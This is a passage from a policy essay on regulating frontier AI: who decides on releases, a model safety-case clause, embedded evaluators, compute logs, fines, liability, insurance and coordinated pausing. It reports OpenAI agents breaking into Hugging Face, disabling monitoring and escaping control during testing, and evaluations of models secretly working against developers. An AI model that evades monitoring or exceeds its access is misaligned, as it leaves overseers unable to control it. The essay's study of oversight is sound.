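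The worked example shows how much this choice matters. Releasing a model immediately was worth 5 to society, and testing it first was worth about 6.6. If the regulator misses its deadline and the model is released untested, society has delayed the launch and learned nothing. The release is then worth only 3, which is 8 for a delayed launch minus an expected harm of 5. With this default, compulsory evaluation is better than none only if the regulator finishes more than about 56 percent of its tests on time.

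Now suppose silence means "wait", and a late test takes twice as long as planned. The delay reduces the value of a launch from 8 to 6. The late test still catches most dangerous models, so it is worth about 4.7. The regulator then needs to be on time in only about 17 percent of cases for the evaluation to be worthwhile. "Go" becomes the better default only if the test takes nearly three times as long as planned.

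All these figures are based on the assumption that developers hold back a model that fails. OpenAI's plan would not require this, because CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If developers released every model regardless of the result, even an on-time evaluation would be worth 3.

US drug law uses both defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The stricter default applies to the step that exposes the most people, but it also delays new drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay accompanying Anthropic's June proposal, Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he blames part of that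 time on regulators' pessimistic assumptions.

Each default also gives someone a reason to stall. If the developer may proceed when the regulator misses its deadline, the developer benefits from answering the regulator's questions slowly. If the developer must wait for a decision, officials can avoid blame by never deciding, since the public would notice a disaster they had allowed more readily than a benefit they had postponed. A drafter can address the developer's stalling by pausing the deadline while the developer owes information, and the officials' stalling by letting a court order them to decide.

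Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, implies about $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. She expects the agency to run short of expert staff before it runs short of computing power, because it would be competing with AI companies' salaries.

### The proposals compared

Amodei's November proposal has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing with a power to block models, evaluators inside each company, a waiting period, and safety requirements that rise with a model's capabilities. During the waiting period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. According to Hot Air, CAISI would set the capability thresholds for the safety requirements and could block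 models that exceeded them without adequate safeguards, even if those models posed no imminent danger.

This goes further than Amodei did in June, when he compared the task to certifying aircraft and asked for a power to block or reverse deployment. It also goes further than the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, according to Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI. Bullock says the industry drafted that bill in October, and that it would have allowed blocking only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm and overridden some state laws. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but wants to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports.

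OpenAI published a second proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), are that the limits should change over time and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal reverses the June plan's default, because a developer that could not demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop. But the Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the text leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

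Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body, which could draw on the companies' expertise and revise its tests faster than a legislature could. But its standards would be as voluntary as the safety frameworks unless a law or a contract among its members let it stop a release.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

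| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | While the question is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Training, internal use and release | A government agency, which can block the step | The model may not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's June plan | Public release | The developer, after CAISI's advice | Release may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
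| OpenAI's November proposal | Passing a capability threshold | Left open | The developer may not pass the threshold |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of advanced AI | Congress | Development stops |

A federal law could also weaken the rules that states already have. OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. Khan warns that Congress could pass the override quickly, while the tests and the agency to run them would take years to build, leaving a period with neither state nor federal protection. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Keeping state law and liability is the safer choice while nobody knows whether the federal rule will work.

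### A model clause

A short rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer could read:

1. This rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year. It applies to each model that is more capable than the last one the agency cleared for that company.
2. Before training such a model, the company must file a plan that states which test results would make it stop. Before large-scale internal use, limited release or general release, it must file a safety case for that step.
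3. The safety case must show that the step would not significantly help anyone to cause a catastrophe, and that the company can keep the model under control. The company must use the cautious end of each estimate. If its tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it must treat the model as having that capability.
4. Within 30 days, the agency must allow the step, allow it on conditions or refuse it, and give written reasons. The company may appeal to a court.
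5. If the agency does not answer in time, it has one further period of 30 days. After that, the company may go ahead with a limited release. It must still wait for an answer before it releases the model generally, publishes the weights or uses the model to build a successor, and it may ask a court to order one.
6. Every 90 days after a refusal, the agency must state what evidence is missing and how the company could supply it.

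The fifth paragraph uses both defaults. Silence means that the company may take a step it can largely undo, but must wait before taking one that it can't undo or that exposes the whole public to risk.

Consider the model whose tests neither showed nor excluded an ability to help beginners make a pathogen. Suppose the agency counts a 20-point rise in beginners' success as significant help. As in the earlier illustration, the trial found a rise of 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 22, and the company expects better prompting to add 3 more. The cautious estimate is the top of the interval plus those 3 points, or 25, so the company must treat the model as dangerous and show that its safeguards are good enough.

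The company probably can't justify general release, because its engineers have not shown that they blocked every way past the safeguards. The agency refuses and asks for either a larger trial or a better account of the safeguards. Four times as many volunteers would halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 12, the new range would be 7 to 17, and adding 3 to the top of that range would give a cautious estimate of exactly 20. The company therefore needs slightly more than four times as many volunteers to bring the estimate below 20.

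Meanwhile, the company files a second safety case for access by forty hospitals that it has vetted and can cut off. That case is much easier to make, and the agency allows the access on condition that the company monitors use. If the agency were too busy to answer, the hospitals would get the model after 60 days, but the public would still have to wait.

OpenAI's June plan would let the company release this model to everyone as soon as CAISI had reported. Under Amodei's plan, whether the company could release it would depend on who had to prove that the risk was acceptable, and on whether the agency's safety requirements covered capabilities that tests had failed to rule out. The bill from Sanders and Casar would already have halted the company's work on advanced models, without any finding about this one.

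The clause's weakest word is "significantly", because it sets no threshold. If the agency set the threshold at 5 points instead of 20, even a perfectly precise trial with an average of 12 would count against the company. The agency would have to publish the threshold before the company ran the trial, or the two sides would spend the 30 days arguing over it.

### Would the rule protect the companies it restrains?

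Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Khan makes a narrower version of this objection to OpenAI's plan, arguing that audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for any start-up about to reach the frontier. The damage would depend on where the threshold was and who paid.

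If compliance costs $20 million per model, it takes up 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Exempting companies below a spending threshold would therefore remove most of the burden on small firms, and the government could pay for new entrants' evaluations. The rule would then cost the leaders more than the companies behind them, the reverse of what Le Pogam fears. His objection remains strong if the leading companies write the tests, because they could choose ones that their models and staff already handle well.

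Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measures of recursive self-improvement together with the companies, using data they supply. Khan considers this the plan's most lasting source of industry influence. Whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it judged, because few others have the skills. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and write the final version itself. She adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves instead of certifying private firms that the developers would pay.

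Le Pogam's further objection, that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch AI off, is not quite right. In his June essay, Amodei limited the power to four risks and asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and in his November essay he asked for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits would be worse.

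The right of appeal in the model clause helps mainly against an arbitrary regulator that blocks AI models it should allow, because a company will challenge a refusal. A captured regulator allows models it should block, and the company that receives permission has no reason to challenge it. Other people may not know about the permission or may lack the legal right to sue. A better clause would make the agency publish its reasons for permissions as well as refusals, and let someone else, such as a state attorney general, contest the permissions.

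### Do fixed waits and thresholds go far enough?

The effect of a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days grows as AI speeds up research, though the length may look arbitrary and any fixed number can go out of date in a fast-moving field. If each new model speeds up research by 20 percent, as assumed earlier, a company loses about 10 to 15 days of progress by waiting. If the new model doubles the speed, the company loses 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company only slightly while new models make little difference to research, and more as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

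The wait could still be too short for people to understand what they have built, which is why Amodei would let an agency extend it. The harder problem is that his description of the models it covers includes the word "significantly", so a developer could make ten small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait, and use every one immediately. Even assuming that the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, Lifland's group's median forecast was that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI's ability to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

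Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Lifland, who favours an early pause, expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If the safety work takes as long as Lifland expects, the two months his group expects from the wait would make little difference. A short wait may be enough to find and fix particular faults if Amodei is right that careful development can make the risks very small. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, which is a reason to let the agency extend the wait and not to rely on the wait alone.

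A permanent limit is difficult to write. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, but AI already does so in some fields. The ban's effect would depend on which abilities counted and in how many of them a model had to surpass humans. Developers also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they train it, so they could break the law without intending to.

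Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce such a cap without deciding whether a particular model was dangerous, and so without relying on safety cases. But the cap would have to fall as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, companies' effective compute could too, even under an unchanged cap.

OpenAI would base its thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a cap on computing, a perplexity threshold would account for better training methods. But perplexity depends on the text used and on how a model divides it into pieces, so a rule would have to fix both. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief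 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different companies are hard to compare. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the limit. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

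## How could such a rule be checked and enforced?

A developer that would gain by breaking a rule of caution has good reason to keep it only if somebody is likely to notice the breach and can impose a large penalty. Larger penalties can partly make up for weak checking. If a breach is worth G to the developer and a regulator has a chance p of discovering it, a fine cancels the expected gain only if it is at least G/p. The firm in the worked example gained about $1.8 billion by skipping a test, so the fine would have to be at least $2 billion if regulators discover nine such breaches in ten, and $18 billion if they discover one in ten.

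Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts a training run inside a data centre. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January is therefore a good test for any method of checking. To confirm the delay, an outsider would have to establish when the company had planned to start, when the run began, and whether staff did much of the same work in between under another name.

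### Public information

The easiest check is to compare a company's promises with what it publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies this way on eight promises dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of them scored zero.

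A company can keep a promise and still score low if it publishes little evidence of doing so. For example, it may guard its weights well but prefer not to describe how. Public evidence about training schedules is similarly limited. The best public evidence for Anthropic's delay is a sentence in its share prospectus, and no published record shows how it used its chips in November.

### Officers, directors and outside reviewers

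A company's own risk officer can see the training plan, the budget and managers' messages about both, so the officer is at least as well placed as any outsider to tell whether a delay is real. But the officer usually reports to the chief executive, who may have announced the delay. Directors are more independent but get most of their information from managers.

Managers find it harder to hide a breach when more people know what the company has promised. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full Frontier Safety Roadmap, while the public gets a redacted version. Hundreds of people could then notice if the company missed a goal and failed to mention it.

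Outside reviewers can test a company's reasoning. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR had the results of capability tests, an audit of the models' alignment, and information about their behaviour in use and their safeguards. The following year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

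METR was willing to contradict a company that gave it access, which is good evidence of its independence. But a review like this starts from material the company supplies. To check whether a run was delayed, a reviewer could compare the start date with the original plan. A company that wanted to look cautious could have put an unrealistically early date in that plan. A rule against starting until specified safeguards work is easier to check than a promise to wait six weeks, because the reviewer can test the safeguards without knowing what managers once intended.

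Reviewers are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. It added that assessors lacked common technical standards, so two of them could examine the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators and called on other developers to accept them. According to The Indian Express, he wanted them to have desks, badges and company laptops, and to check that a company followed the practices it claimed to. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

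Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

By mid-November the two companies had arrangements of very different depth:

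| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no details of model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with limits on which staff it may talk to |
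| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in its first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six METR employees have roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has the lowest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level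 see more and can publish without approval.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over this, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not describe all its discussions accurately, and that it reserved approval rights only with firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

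OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four assessors on November 16. The assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

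Under an unusual restriction, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

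Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such checking was the main job Amodei had described. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism.

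METR's team could probably date Anthropic's delayed run by asking the staff who planned it, reading the relevant documents and seeing when work began. Anthropic treats details of computing and training as commercially sensitive, so METR might have to publish its conclusion without the figures behind it. At OpenAI, METR might notice a pause in the run it is examining, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. But nobody there is assigned to check whether the company started a run when it said it would.

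Access is of limited use without enough people to examine the material. Mother Jones reports that two METR researchers and one from another organisation spent six days on site investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An assessor who relies on AI to look for AI misbehaviour may also miss problems that both systems have learned to overlook.

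### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire has more obvious commercial ties to the industry. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

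An evaluator that takes no money still depends on the company for access, and the company can choose someone else next time if the evaluator publishes something embarrassing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

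Safety research organisations have reputations to protect and may resist pressure better than Gujarat's auditors did. But judging a model's alignment is harder than measuring smoke, so a second team would find it harder to expose a biased assessment. A law could copy the experiment by having a public agency assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. If there were enough qualified evaluators, a company would then gain nothing by preferring a lenient one.

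Evaluators have obtained better terms over time without such a law. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their work in July and August but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, whereas Transluce may say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to the committee.

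### Records of computing use

A large training run is difficult to hide from anyone who can see what the chips are doing. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 200,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 58 days, and the chips would constantly exchange data throughout. Serving customers looks different because small groups of chips can answer separate requests.

A data centre's electricity use would reveal much less. A company short of chips will keep them all busy, so it may use the same amount of power whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers. Job logs can show the difference, because they record which program ran on which chips and for how long. If evaluators or a regulator received a copy, which staff couldn't alter, of the central logs that Anthropic plans to keep, they could date the start of a run to the hour. Where a developer rents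 its chips, they could also check its records against the cloud provider's.

These logs wouldn't show whether a series of smaller experiments in December was ordinary research or early work on the delayed model. Embedded evaluators would have to read the code and talk to the researchers to find out. The logs also wouldn't show the original plan, unless the company had reserved chips for November and then given them up. A reservation is better evidence than a date in a planning document because it costs money. Rival governments would need records that neither side could fake, which is harder than supervising a company at home.

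### Employees who report a breach

Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken a safety promise. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

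An employee who knew that a delayed run had secretly started could use this protection if the early start broke the company's published framework, since breaking the framework violates the law. It is less clear whether the protection would apply if the early start only contradicted an essay by the chief executive. The protection also does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in some respects. It protects contractors and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press.

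The omission of evaluators matters because of a dispute at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three reject the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

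The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, or it would be less willing to let evaluators in. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from being frank with outsiders. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, according to Mowshowitz, and all three regard OpenAI's November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. A law could reduce the uncertainty by adding accredited evaluators to the list of people staff may safely report to. Employees would then know in advance which conversations were protected, and the company could still punish leaks to anyone else.

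### Fines and court orders

A fine that grows with the developer's turnover can still be too small if breaches are hard to discover. In the worked example, the EU's maximum fine would cancel the gain at a turnover of $60 billion, assuming the company is certain to pay. If regulators discovered only one breach in ten, the turnover would have to be $600 billion.

California's fines under SB 53 are much smaller, but the state can also use other laws. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court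 counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. The sum could be much larger if the court counted differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. This penalty grows with the gain, but by itself it deters only if discovery is certain, because a company that has to return its profit half the time still keeps half of it on average.

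A court order could therefore matter more than the money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices. A judge could require secure test environments or monitoring, and punish OpenAI for ignoring the order. The order would make voluntary precautions legally binding, but only for one company and only after the incident.

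If a company began training a model six weeks before it was allowed to, a regulator could cancel the head start by forbidding the company to use or sell the model for six weeks after completion. If the regulator expected to discover only half of such breaches, it could double the wait. It wouldn't have to estimate what the head start was worth in dollars. The order would come too late if thieves had already copied the model or the company had published its weights.

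### Liability for carelessness

Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and would divide responsibility according to fault. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that liability without regulation is not enough to ensure safety, and agrees because the incentives "do not line up".

American judges sometimes decide what reasonable care requires by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the worked example, testing a model with a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous cuts the expected harm from $5 billion to $1 billion and costs society about $2.4 billion in delay and false alarms. The test saves more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is careless. If the chance of danger is 0.1 percent, the test prevents only $0.8 billion of expected harm, and skipping it is reasonable.

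Victims usually also have to show that the skipped precaution would more likely than not have prevented their injury. They can meet that standard if the precaution was a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models, but not if it catches only 40 percent. A developer that never ran the test has an advantage, since nobody can be sure what the test would have found. Courts could remove this advantage by presuming that a test the developer should have run would have revealed the danger.

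Claims of rushed testing have already reached the courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. In the California case, Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In both cases, the plaintiffs use the alleged haste as evidence of carelessness. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law in the California case.

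OpenAI has replied to Bonta that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If every developer skips a precaution, each can say it met industry standards. American courts don't have to accept this defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, the judges held that a whole industry could be careless. If common practice set the legal standard, developers competing to cut precautions would lower that standard too.

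Lawsuits can also penalise companies for disclosing risks. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. These disclosures make it harder for OpenAI to call the break-in unforeseeable. A rival that had published nothing would have given him less evidence. Compulsory reporting reduces this problem because a company can't then protect itself by staying silent.

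### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns. If the firm in the worked example has $300 billion and a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of harm, liability makes it bear at most 30 percent of the loss, well below the roughly 55 percent at which it would choose to test. It values immediate release at $4.5 billion and testing first at about $3.5 billion, so it skips the test even though a catastrophe would bankrupt it. After the worst catastrophes, there might also be no working court, or nobody left to sue.

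The people at risk from AI mostly can't reduce that risk themselves. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for dealing with them.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked a catastrophe it could not pay for in full. Suppose careless practices cause 50 accidents of $100 million each for every $1 trillion catastrophe, and the firm could pay only $300 billion towards the catastrophe. Dividing the remaining $700 billion among the 50 accidents adds $14 billion in damages to each one. The developer would then pay for the larger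 risk before the catastrophe happens, while it still has the money.

The size of the award depends on the ratio of accidents to catastrophes, which nobody knows. The law is another obstacle, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 140 times the compensation. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event he has in mind, since the direct damage was small compared with what a more capable model might do. A near miss that injures nobody would still lead to no award, because nobody would have grounds to sue.

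Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion loss would have to charge at least $5 billion for the untested model. It could charge about $1.1 billion for a model that had passed the test, because most dangerous models would have failed. That saving is large enough to make the firm test first, but no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. With cover of $100 billion, the premiums fall to about $500 million and $110 million, and the saving is less than the revenue lost to the delay. The insurer might still demand the test, but its incentive to do so would be only a tenth of society's, because it would cover only a tenth of the loss.

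One of Saeri's experts suggested a jointly owned insurer, which would spread such a claim among the developers. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to a legal limit. Five AI developers that each promised $100 billion could together pay for half of the catastrophe in the example. The careless company's own share would be no larger than before, so the arrangement would make it more careful only if the other four inspected its work and could refuse to cover it. They would have the expertise to do this and $400 billion at stake. But inspections would also give them a close look at a rival's plans, and refusing cover could let them exclude new competitors, so a regulator would have to supervise the insurer too.

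## Can rival companies and countries slow down together?

A regulator can make developers in its own country wait, but it can't fine a laboratory abroad, and the United States doesn't yet make any developer wait. Companies and governments that want to slow down without losing ground therefore need an agreement with their rivals. The easiest kind to offer is a promise to slow down if the rivals do too.

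In the simplified two-team race described earlier, a team's chance of ending up with a working AI of its own was 50 percent if both teams took full precautions, 35 percent if both cut them, and about 25 percent if it was careful alone. A team can avoid that last outcome by promising to be careful only if its rival is too, provided it can see what the rival is doing. Its chance rises to 50 percent if the rival accepts and stays at 35 percent if the rival refuses, so it loses nothing by making the offer first.

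The promise is weaker if the rival can cheat. A team that accepts and then secretly cuts its precautions raises its own chance to about 53 percent. If the honest team finds out in time to respond, both are back at 35 percent. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 16 percent, so even rough checks would be enough here. But this assumes the cheating team knows that cutting precautions is dangerous. A team that wrongly thinks the precautions are useless expects 50 percent if it keeps its word, about 75 percent if it cheats unnoticed, and 50 percent if the other team catches it. Since it expects to be no worse off if caught, only a penalty would stop it from cheating.

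A promise that depends on every rival accepting it also becomes less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all four accept is only 66 percent.

Anthropic made a prominent offer of this kind in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. If systems existed for checking that others had stopped, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, not a commitment. The checking systems don't exist yet, and as with the conditions in its safety policy, Anthropic would be free to continue if it doubted a rival's compliance. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and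 who adjudicates, but it left all three open.

Appeals without conditions have done no better. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### When one company's model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a fuller scheme in 2023, which they called coordinated pausing. It has five steps, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises them:

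1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
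5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's new model turns out to be good at helping beginners make a pathogen. If A stopped alone, companies B and C could sell comparable models to its customers. Under the scheme, B and C stop too, so A loses much less by admitting the failure.

The pause would still set the leader back more than its followers. If C is six months behind A, it has no similar model to pause and can keep working until it has one. After a four-month pause, C is only two months behind. A leader would therefore have a reason to want easy tests, while a follower would have a reason to want hard ones. Developers could also argue about which models are "similar", since a company that persuaded the others its model was different could carry on.

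Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. According to Felstead, the legal risk in the United States depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version | What the developers do | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another to accept tests, report failures and pause | High |
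| Mutual auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports any developer's failure | Lower, but one company's failure still stops another's product |
| Legal requirement | They obey a law that makes them pause | None |

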